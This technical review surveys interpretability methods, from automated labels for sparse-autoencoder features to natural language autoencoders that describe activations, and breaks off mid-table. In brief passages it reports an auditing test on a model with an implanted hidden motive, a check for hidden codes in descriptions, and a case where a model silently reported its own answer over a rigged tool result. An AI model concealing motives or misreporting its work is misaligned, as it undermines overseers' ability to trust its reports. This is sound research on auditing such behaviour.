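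Herrewijnen and colleagues propose, among other uses, a model that presents the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leaves the decision to the doctor. Yet they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". The two positions are compatible if evidence about the patient is treated separately from explanations of how the model reached its answer. A doctor can check whether a test result supports a diagnosis, regardless of how the model arrived at that diagnosis. The benefit still depends on the reader's expertise, since people often find explanations persuasive even when the model's answer is wrong.

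The refused loan applicant has no such way to check what the bank's model did. If the model's explanation gives her debt as the reason when her income caused the refusal, she could spend a year paying off the debt and be refused again.

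## Labels and concepts for a network's internal features (2023–2026)

A self-explanation covers one answer, but researchers also want to know what the parts inside a network respond to, and there are too many to examine by hand. The simplest part is a neuron, which contributes one number to an activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a set that can contain millions. Each direction is an *internal feature*. In the bank's language model, one feature might be active whenever an application mentions insecure work. A label describes a single feature wherever it occurs, unlike the free-text descriptions of whole activations covered later.

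### How a model writes and tests a label

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 read passages marked with the activity of one neuron in GPT-2, an older model, and write a short label for the neuron. GPT-4 then used the label to predict the neuron's activity at each word. The score, called *simulation*, is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. OpenAI released labels for every neuron in GPT-2 and called them imperfect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the most confident labels.

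Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, made automated interpretation cheap enough for sparse autoencoders. They ran the target model on 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and, for each feature, picked 40 short passages in which it was active. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, read these passages with the active tokens marked and wrote a label. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200. Testing the labels costs more, so they proposed cheaper tests, including *detection* and *fuzzing*.

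| Test | What the scoring model does with the label | What it rewards | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activity at every token | Naming the right tokens, and how active they are | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Says whether a whole passage activates the feature | Naming the right kind of passage | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Says whether the marked tokens are the active ones | Naming the right tokens | $676 | 0.69 |

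A label that names the right tokens but omits the context they must appear in can score well on fuzzing but badly on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test. Typical scores are moderate. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. All three tests measure fidelity to the feature's activity, and none checks what the network does with the feature.

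### A label that misses the weak cases

In 2024, EleutherAI, Paulo's research group, gave the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that 200 of 10,000 passages contain "stop". The feature is strongly active in 40 that say "don't stop", weakly active in 60 that say "won't stop", and inactive in the other 100, which mention things like bus stops.

A label's *precision* is the share of passages matching the label that activate the feature. Its *recall* is the share of passages activating the feature that match the label.

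| Label | Precision | Recall, strong cases | Recall, weak cases | Recall, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" after "don't" | 40/40 = 100% | 40/40 = 100% | 0/60 = 0% | 40/100 = 40% |
| "Stop" | 100/200 = 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100/100 = 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first label fits the strongest cases perfectly but misses every weak one. Whether a test reveals this depends on its passages. The next table gives each label's detection accuracy, assuming the scoring model applies the label without mistakes.

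| Test passages | "Stop" after "don't" | "Stop" | "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 strongest, 40 random inactive | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| All 100 active, 100 random inactive | 70% | 99.5% | 100% |
| All 100 active, 100 inactive with "stop" | 70% | 50% | 100% |

The first test barely distinguishes the labels. The second catches the narrow label but not the broad one, because only about 1% of random inactive passages contain "stop". The third catches both. EleutherAI concluded that random counterexamples are a weak check on precision and that simulation favours recall. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) warns that scoring still depends too much on recall, so broad labels can score well even when they are inaccurate. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds harder counterexamples, in which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active.

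In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 formulas for scoring explanations. They started from a correct record of where a concept occurs, then made it too narrow by deleting about half of the cases, or too broad by adding cases that did not belong. A sound score should fall both times. Only five formulas passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision–recall curve. Correlation failed, however, when they calculated it on a mixture of random passages and those that activate the neuron most strongly, which is how researchers usually run simulation to save money. The choice of passages caused this failure, since the formula was unchanged.

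In the "stop" example, full coverage takes two extra words. A feature with twenty kinds of weak case would need a long list unless some general phrase fit them all and nothing else, and there may be no such phrase. EleutherAI noticed that weak activity is often less related to a feature's main meaning, especially in autoencoders with fewer features. The feature itself then makes brevity and coverage conflict, so a better label writer could not fix the problem. A larger autoencoder might, and Paulo and colleagues did find higher scores for autoencoders with more features, but none of their scores accounts for label length.

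### Strong examples or varied ones

The label also depends on which passages the labelling model reads. When Paulo and colleagues showed the model only the passages that activated a feature most strongly, the labels were concise and specific and better at excluding inactive passages, but they missed many weak activations. Labels based on passages from the whole activation range covered weak activations better, though some were too broad to be informative. On average, labels from the whole range scored higher on both detection and fuzzing.

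That average comes from a test that covers the whole range, with ten active passages from each tenth. The advantage would not have appeared if the researchers had tested only on the strongest cases. Someone who wants to know what a feature most clearly stands for may still prefer the concise label, but using labels to monitor a model requires knowing about the weak cases too.

Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the stronger model, did not score much higher than those by Llama 3.1 70B, and both were about as good as a person's. EleutherAI also tried giving the model extra information and asking it to reason step by step, which tended to make the labels vaguer.

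Current practice varies. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to ten of the strongest passages plus five from each quarter of the range, and asks for one sentence. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses only the strongest passages and asks for one concise description. According to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), labels are typically 10 to 20 tokens long, which leaves little room for exceptions.

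### What activates a feature and what it does

A label based on activating text can also miss how the feature affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active on text about business and competition and makes words about war more likely. The input text and the output words together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

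They compared three sources for a label:

- The first is the usual one, text that strongly activates the feature.
- *Vocabulary projection* multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into word scores. The labelling model sees the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most.
- *Token change* runs the model on 32 random prompts with and without the feature turned up, and lists the tokens whose scores changed most.

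The researchers tested every label in two ways. To test whether it described what activates the feature, they had a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. To test whether it described the feature's effects, they had the target model write text with the feature turned up, then with each of two random features turned up instead. A judge had to pick the set of texts that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

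Labels from activating text predicted activity better than labels from vocabulary projection or token change, but they were worse at predicting effects. On activity, for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, labels from activating text passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for vocabulary projection and 74.0% for token change. On effects, for one group of Gemma 2 features, they passed 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for vocabulary projection and 54.9% for token change. This pattern held across all the models and types of feature in the study.

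The two goals conflict less than these figures suggest, because combining the sources usually improved both scores. For Gemma 2, the combinations did 6% to 10% better than the best single source on each test. Giving the labelling model all the evidence at once generally worked better on the activity test, while joining the finished labels end to end worked better on the effects test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that longer labels suit the activity test and concise ones suit the effects test. But they did not vary length alone, and several labels joined together are not obviously concise.

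Some features are hard to describe by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues describe one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. Its label scored only 0.6 on detection, because the feature is active in many kinds of text where such a word might come next. They also found a slight tendency for features with poor fuzzing scores to have effects that were easier to describe. A meaningful feature can therefore score low because its label describes the text that activates it rather than its effect on the model's output.

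### Rewarding labels that trigger the feature

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a feature's real activity to train the labelling model. The model receives the feature's direction, without any example text, and proposes several labels. A second model writes passages to fit each label, and the label's score is the strongest activity that any of its passages produces in the feature. Training then favours the label with the highest score over one that scored lower.

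One feature's label was at first "references to naval ships and their specifications", and passages written from it never activated the feature. After two rounds of training, the label had grown from 7 words to 17 and now mentioned shipbuilding, the Royal Navy and what became of the ships. Passages written from the new label activated the feature every time. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the trained model's labels scored 46.1% on this kind of test, compared with 38.9% for GPT-5's and 40.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The trained model's labels also did better in most of the other comparisons.

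But the reward counts only the strongest response. In the "stop" example, the label "stop" after "don't" would earn the full reward, since text written to fit it already triggers the feature as strongly as possible. The main tests also start from text written to fit the label, so they don't count the active passages that the label misses either. The training clearly made labels more precise, but its effect on recall is uncertain.

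### Drawing what the label describes

In 2024, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues introduced a similar test for image models, called CoSy. An image generator creates images from a neuron's label, and the target model processes them along with a control set of ordinary photographs. One score, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen photograph, so a random label would score 0.5. The other score measures how much higher the neuron's average activation is for the generated images than for the photographs.

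The researchers first tested CoSy on output neurons, whose correct labels they knew. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels averaged 0.44 to 0.49. They then compared three labelling methods on neurons inside six models. Average AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.96 for INVERT, from 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and from 0.44 to 0.65 for MILAN. INVERT had an advantage because it chooses its labels by maximising AUC.

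MILAN scored poorly partly because it often produces labels such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard for the image generator to draw. Such a label could fail even if it were true of the neuron. Kopf and colleagues reply that an explanation should be understandable anyway. That is a reasonable demand, but the score then combines faithfulness with how easy the label is to picture. All the methods did worse on a network's earlier layers, which detect simple patterns that are difficult to put into words.

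CoSy also has trouble detecting labels that are too narrow. If a neuron responds equally to cats and dogs, drawings of dogs activate it as strongly as drawings of pets in general, so "dog" and "pet" get about the same score. The test doesn't measure what else activates the neuron. Neither of CoSy's scores is among the five that passed the checks by Oikarinen and colleagues.

### Concepts that look right and predict badly

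Other methods explain an image model's answer with several concepts. They automatically find directions in the model's activations, illustrate each direction with image patches, such as patches of wheels or headlights, and give it a weight for each class. Earlier experiments showed that such concepts can be harder to recognise than the answers they explain. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) asked whether the concepts and weights shown to the reader are enough to recover the model's output.

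The SURF measure scores each class by multiplying the strength of each concept by its weight and adding up the results. The model's last layer also computes a weighted sum, so a perfect match is possible. One part of SURF calculates the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the resulting probabilities and the model's own. Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the explanation gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Both favour the first class, but the error is (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.5.

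Earlier measures gave bad explanations good scores. One reconstructs the model's activation from the concepts and runs the model's own last layer on the result, without using the weights shown to the reader. When Kumar and Ahuja replaced those weights with random numbers, the measure still gave a perfect faithfulness score, while SURF's probability error rose from 0 to 0.862.

They then tested seven methods on a classifier of everyday objects, with five concepts per class. The table shows five of them.

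| Method | Same top answer as the model | Probability error (0 is best, 1 is worst) |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that many visually compelling explanations are unfaithful. In the terms used here, SURF measures fidelity because it compares outputs, and it is strict because it counts errors on every class. Several of the methods find concepts for a class using only images of that class, and they make errors on images of other classes. Some of those errors hardly matter to a reader who only wants to know why a network classified one photograph as a submarine.

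Using more concepts did not reliably improve fidelity. As the number of concepts grew, CDISCO, CRAFT, ICE and one other method improved little or got worse on at least one measure, so having too few concepts does not fully explain their poor fidelity. HU-MCD and a related method improved steadily and then levelled off. The explanation that scores perfectly on SURF consists of the last layer's weights, with one direction per class. It is as short as possible and completely accurate, but nobody has a name for those directions. The difficulty at this layer is finding concepts that people can understand, which the number of concepts does not measure.

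### Generated images as examples of a concept

In some methods, the user chooses a concept, such as "striped", and supplies images of it. The program subtracts the average activation for random images from the average for the concept's images to get a direction that represents the concept. Collecting the images takes work, so *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an image generator could supply them, using 41 concepts, three generators and four image classifiers.

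The directions from generated and real images had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 to 0.59, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity varied widely between concepts, at 0.71 to 0.87 for "honeycombed" but only 0.16 to 0.31 for "cast iron". Generated images of a concept also resembled one another more than real ones did, with an average similarity of 0.86 to 0.91 compared with 0.74, so a set of generated images can lack much of the variety of real ones even when each image looks realistic.

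The researchers also had an image generator remove the concept from pictures of a relevant class, for example by erasing the grass around a golf ball. This should lower the concept's measured importance. It fell by 0.031 on average when real images defined the concept, but by only 0.013 to 0.016 when generated images did. The target models and edited pictures were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the source of the examples.

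Kopf and colleagues had found that classifiers respond to generated images much as they do to real ones, though slightly more strongly. The two results are compatible because CoSy needs only typical examples, which image generators produce well, whereas a concept's direction also depends on how much its examples vary. Astolfi and colleagues used fixed prompts and did not train the generators further, so more varied prompts or a few real examples might narrow the gap.

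## Explanations trained to reconstruct a model's activations (2026)

A label for an internal feature covers one direction in a network's activations, so understanding a whole activation requires combining many labels. The *natural language autoencoders* that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026 describe the whole activation directly. Training rewards a description mainly for how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it, so no examples of correct descriptions are needed.

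### Two models and a round trip

The method uses three copies of a language model. The target stays unchanged, the *verbaliser* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation.

A language model converts each token of its prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. The verbaliser is prompted to write four or five snippets describing an activation, and its prompt contains one placeholder token. The program replaces the placeholder's numbers with the target's activation, so the activation enters the verbaliser as if it were a word. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the description as input, and a learned linear formula converts its own final activation into an estimate of the target's activation.

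Plain copies of the target do not work, because the verbaliser has never met an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at a random point, and lists the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. One snippet, about arrests at the Korean court in 1519, broke off at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's list included the formal style of a chronicle and the need to complete the name "Joseon". The verbaliser learns to write such a list from the target's activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. Claude sees only the text, so its lists are guesses about the target. (The effect of starting from false guesses comes later.)

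After the warm start, each round of training works as follows:

1. The verbaliser writes several descriptions *z* of the same activation *h*.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into an estimate, AR(*z*).
3. Ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its estimates closer to *h*.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write the descriptions that led to better estimates.

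Both models are trying to lower the same loss, the average squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one:

loss = E‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because it affects the loss only through its choice of words, and a gradient cannot pass through that choice. With *h̄* as the average activation, the reconstruction score is

score = 1 − E‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

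For example, if guessing the average gives a loss of 0.8 and the reconstructor's loss is 0.24, the score is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds roughly the same amount to the score. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors.

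### Keeping the text readable

In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising. The warm start gives the verbaliser a readable style, and a penalty keeps it close to that style. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the verbaliser's current word probabilities and those it had just after the warm start. It grows when the verbaliser starts to assign high probability to words that were previously unlikely.

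Text can look normal and still carry a hidden code that only the reconstructor can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by rewriting the descriptions and measuring the score again. Shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which is good evidence against a code based on exact wording or order.

Condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, as did removing statements that contradicted one another. The effect of condensing reflects the usual conflict between simplicity and completeness. The effect of removing contradictions suggests that an inconsistent description can carry more information about the activation than a consistent one. Several incompatible guesses may help a reconstructor, which can output an activation somewhere between them, but they confuse a human reader.

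The quality of the writing declined steadily during training, apparently in part because the verbaliser's reward used the logarithm of the distance between the real and rebuilt activations. In informal experiments without the logarithm, the writing was substantially better at the same reconstruction score, although training was slower and scores on one test of informativeness were slightly lower.

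The descriptions are also long, at about 500 tokens per activation, compared with 10 to 20 for a typical feature label. Describing every activation at one layer for a 10,000-token conversation would produce about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for conversations longer than roughly 10,000 tokens.

### Testing the descriptions by editing them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tested the descriptions on five tasks where they could anticipate something the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Results improved during training on all five tasks for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on a classification task rose from 83% to 86%. These results show that training makes the descriptions more informative, but not that the descriptions offer anything the original text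 does not, because a model that could read that text would do well on all five tasks.

A more demanding test used a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally completes it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the target's activation at the line break.

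When they added enough of the difference, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

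Adding "mouse" to an activation might make the word more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem because the edited word is not the expected output. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed only "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and again added the difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The original tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and it did not appear in the public version of the model.

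These experiments are good evidence that the edited words correspond to something the target uses, but they provide no such evidence for the rest of the description. The description for the couplet also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appeared nowhere in the prompt.

Descriptions with invented details can still be useful. Anthropic gave an AI investigator a model with an implanted hidden motive. With natural language autoencoders, the investigator identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, even without access to the training data used to implant it. With other interpretability tools, it succeeded in less than 3%.

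### True themes and invented details

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check each against the text the target model had processed. The results for Opus 4.6 depended heavily on how specific the claim was.

| Type of claim | Example | Share supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
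| Named entity | The text mentions a Korean figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | A supposed quotation | 24% |

False claims were usually related to the passage's subject. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore reads descriptions for their themes and looks for independent evidence before relying on them. For the refused loan applicant, a recurring mention of insecure employment would deserve more trust than the name of an employer.

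One experiment suggested that training should reduce false claims. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one. Removing a false claim related to the text also did more harm than removing an unrelated false claim, which Šekrst and Geld take as a sign that the reward tracks closeness to the subject rather than truth. Both patterns were noisy, however, and the share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

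A forum post, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, suggests why invented details persist. It describes an autoencoder trained on Qwen 3.6-27B. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations in the autoencoder's descriptions with others of the same kind lowered the reconstruction score by 0.219 on average, while changing the topic and style but keeping the specific details lowered it by only 0.072. Yet a language model judge found that the source text did not support about 90% of the original details.

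A false name can help the reconstructor if the verbaliser uses it consistently. For example, naming the wrong king from the right dynasty gives the reconstructor more information than "a historical figure" does. The evidence on how much details matter is mixed. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* changed one claim at a time in another model's descriptions and found that reconstruction depended on very few of the claims, though details may matter more in combination than individually.

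### Three separate judges

If false details can help reconstruction, a single score cannot show whether a description is good. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, therefore graded descriptions on three properties. They retrained natural language autoencoders for three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. The same language model judged all three properties, with different information for each.

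| Judge | What it receives | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | The description and a question with possible answers | Whether the description contains enough information to answer |
| Source support | The description and the original text | The share of claims that the text contradicts or does not support |
| Writing | The description only | The number of unclear, contradictory or repetitive passages |

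The utility judge answers questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, picks its real continuation from ten options, and predicts whether the target model answered a user, refused or asked for clarification. The source-support judge ignores predictions about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation, because these cannot be checked against the original text. Its verdicts therefore measure confabulation about the text rather than faithfulness to the model.

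One Qwen description shows why the judges need to be separate. In the source, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The source-support judge marked the names as false, and the writing judge marked them as contradicting one another. A reader could still learn from the description that the passage gave somebody's real name. Two of the invented surnames also resemble "Grizzell", so they may have helped the reconstructor.

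A description can also do well on the utility questions by conveying only the general topic. To check for this, Lek and colleagues used *hard negatives*, which are descriptions of closely related texts with a different answer. For example, one text might say that Alice lent Bob a book, and the other that Bob was the lender and Alice the borrower. The judge answers a question about the first text twice, once with its own description and once with that of the second text. The score is

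log(probability of the correct answer with the right description / its probability with the wrong one)

If the right description gives the correct answer a probability of 80% and the wrong one gives it 20%, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. If both descriptions convey only that somebody lent a book, both probabilities are 50% and the score is 0.

Average scores rose from 0.6–1.1 after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred training steps. Most of this increase came from the wrong descriptions becoming more misleading, partly because the score allows more room for that. Without a description, the judge was at chance on these two-option questions, so the right description could add at most log 2, or 0.69. Its contribution rose from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49, which means the typical probability of the correct answer, given the right description, rose from about 60–67% to 68–82%. The descriptions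 came to contain more specific information, but a reader with the right description benefited less than the full score suggests.

### Usefulness and confabulation rise together

As the reconstruction score rose, the descriptions became more useful but also less accurate about the text and worse written. Lek and colleagues divided the levels of unsupported claims and writing defects at each checkpoint by their levels just after the warm start, then averaged the two ratios into one index. Across the checkpoints of a training run, this index correlated with the reconstruction score at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

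These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other. The index also seems to reflect writing defects more than confabulation. For example, if the share of unsupported claims rises from 70% to 77% and writing defects rise from 0.6 to 1.5 per description, the ratios are 1.1 and 2.5, and the index is 1.8, almost entirely because of the writing defects. Similarly, in the real figures, the share of unsupported claims was already high after the warm start and rose by no more than 11 percentage points, while writing defects roughly doubled or more.

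Still, confabulation rose in these models, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found it roughly constant in theirs. The difference may come from the models or from how the judges checked the claims. With descriptions from the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, the utility judge picked the correct continuation 97% to 99% of the time, but the source did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in those descriptions.

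### Information that the loss cannot reward

Lek and colleagues use a geometric example to show what the reconstruction loss misses. Suppose an activation is an arrow of length 1 that points right, left, up or down with equal probability. The reconstructor reads a description and has to answer with a single arrow, also of length 1. If **μ** is the average of the arrows that the description leaves possible, the lowest loss the reconstructor can expect is

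2 − 2‖**μ**‖

The paper applies this formula to the description "horizontal". The table adds "right or up", which also leaves two candidates.

| Description | Arrows still possible | Average arrow | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right, left, up, down | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Right, left | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right, up | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
| "Right" | Right | (1, 0) | 0 |

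"Horizontal" rules out half the possibilities but doesn't reduce the reconstructor's average error. If the reconstructor outputs "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. If it outputs "up", the error is always 2. Given "right or up", it can output a diagonal arrow between the two, and its squared error is 0.59 whichever is correct.

The two descriptions are equally informative in that both halve the number of candidates, but the loss treats them differently because it depends only on the average of the remaining candidates. In a language model, a description might correctly convey that a strong verdict is coming, but not whether it will be praise or condemnation. If praise and condemnation lay in exactly opposite directions, this description could earn no reward. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and are unlikely to cancel out exactly,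 so the example shows that the loss can fail to reward correct information, but not how often this matters.

### Rewarding a description for helping to remove noise

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. Like a diffusion model for images, the reconstructor learns to remove the noise. Each description earns its reward as follows:

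1. The program mixes the activation *h* with random noise ε to get *x* = *a*·*h* + *b*·ε, where *a*² + *b*² = 1.
2. The reconstructor reads the description, examines *x* and estimates the noise, which amounts to estimating the clean activation.
3. The program repeats this at many noise levels, from nearly clean to almost pure noise.
4. It adds up the squared errors, and the description gets a higher reward for a lower total.

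In symbols, with ε̂ as the reconstructor's estimate of the noise and λ = log(*a*²/*b*²) as the noise level, the reward is

R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

with λ running from −8 (mostly noise) to 8 (mostly signal).

In the paper's illustration, the true arrow points right, at (1, 0), and noise has moved it to (0.55, 0.5). Without a description, "right" has a probability of about 51% and "up" about 44%. The best estimate lies between them at (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out "up" and raises the probability of "right" to 96%. The estimate moves to (0.91, 0), and the squared error falls to 0.008.

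"Right or up" hardly helps in this case, because the noise already leaves only those two candidates likely, and the error is still 0.43. It helps more when the noise pushes the arrow towards "left" or "down". The new reward scores the two descriptions equally. Averaged over the noise and summed over all the levels, each scores about log 2, or 0.69, higher than no description, which is the information gained by halving the number of equally likely candidates.

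Most of the variation in reward between competing descriptions comes from the middle noise levels. In tests on Qwen, values of λ between −4 and 4 accounted for about 96% of it. When the activation is nearly clean, the reconstructor hardly needs the description. When the activation is pure noise, the task is the same as before, and only the average matters.

Lek and colleagues compared Flow-NLA with the original method on the same three target models. The utility column shows the average of the scores on the three kinds of question.

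| Target model | Method | Utility | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 84.1% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 83.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Original | 87.6% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 88.3% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Original | 82.4% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 81.1% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

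Flow-NLA's explanations had less confabulation and fewer writing defects for every model, while utility changed by about one point at most. Since the target models were the same, much of the original conflict must come from the generator. However, Flow-NLA mostly prevented training from adding confabulation. It removed little of the confabulation already present after the warm start, and most of its claims were still unsupported.

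The arrows do not fully explain this improvement. They show that the new reward credits true information that the old one ignored, but not that it penalises false information. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported wording. Perhaps vague but true statements now score well enough to compete with invented details. The two methods also differed in other ways; for example, Flow-NLA scored descriptions with a running average of recent reconstructors rather than the latest one, which may have made training more stable. Lek and colleagues caution against attributing the whole effect to the reward and leave open whether better reconstruction must increase confabulation.

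### Rewarding details that match the text

*Fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* targets false details directly by adding a fact-checking term to the original reward. The term is the share of names, numbers and similar details in the description that appear word for word in the source. If a description mentions "Jake" and "17" and only "Jake" is in the source, it scores 0.5.

Over 800 further training steps, this share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while the reconstruction score hardly changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. This suggests the two goals need not conflict, at least in this model and at this fairly low level of reconstruction. But the post includes no comparison with an autoencoder trained for the same number of extra steps under the original reward, so reconstruction might have improved more without the new term. The verbaliser can also raise its fact-checking score by mentioning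 fewer details. In the example, leaving out "17" would raise the score to 1.

Lek and colleagues decided against using the source text in their reward because it would draw descriptions away from what the activation contains. A case study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues illustrates the risk. A user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and a separate analysis of its internal features supported this.

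At that point, the number 491 did not appear in the text, so an exact-match reward would treat a correct description of the model's calculation as fabricated. The criteria themselves conflict, because a description cannot keep strictly to the source text and also report results the model has computed beyond it.

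## What a good reconstruction score does not show (2026)

People still judge natural language autoencoders mainly by their reconstruction score, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warned that a description can score well without being true. Several studies later in 2026 tested how false a description can be without lowering the score, and how much a reader can still learn from such a description.

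### Starting from false guesses

Zhang and Turner tested how much the finished descriptions depend on Claude's guesses in the warm start. They used Anthropic's published code to train several autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, changing only what they asked Claude to write. With ordinary guesses, the final score was 0.70.

In the first experiment, every guess contained the same added sentence: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbaliser put this sentence in all its descriptions, but it stopped within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the training. In the second experiment, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the content of the guesses, for instance by comparing a list in the text to the city's merchant networks. After 100 rounds, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 rounds 0.6% did.

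Training probably removed the remark because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a remark that didn't help the reconstructor took up space that other words could use. A true remark repeated in every description would have been just as useless, so these two experiments show that training removes irrelevant text but don't show that it removes false text.

In the third experiment, Zhang and Turner asked Claude for false statements related to the passage. For an advertisement about arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. A judge model then checked the claims in the trained verbalisers' descriptions of 1,000 new passages.

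| Claude's guesses | Reconstructor's score on the guesses | Final score | Claims true of the text after the warm start | Claims true of the text at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
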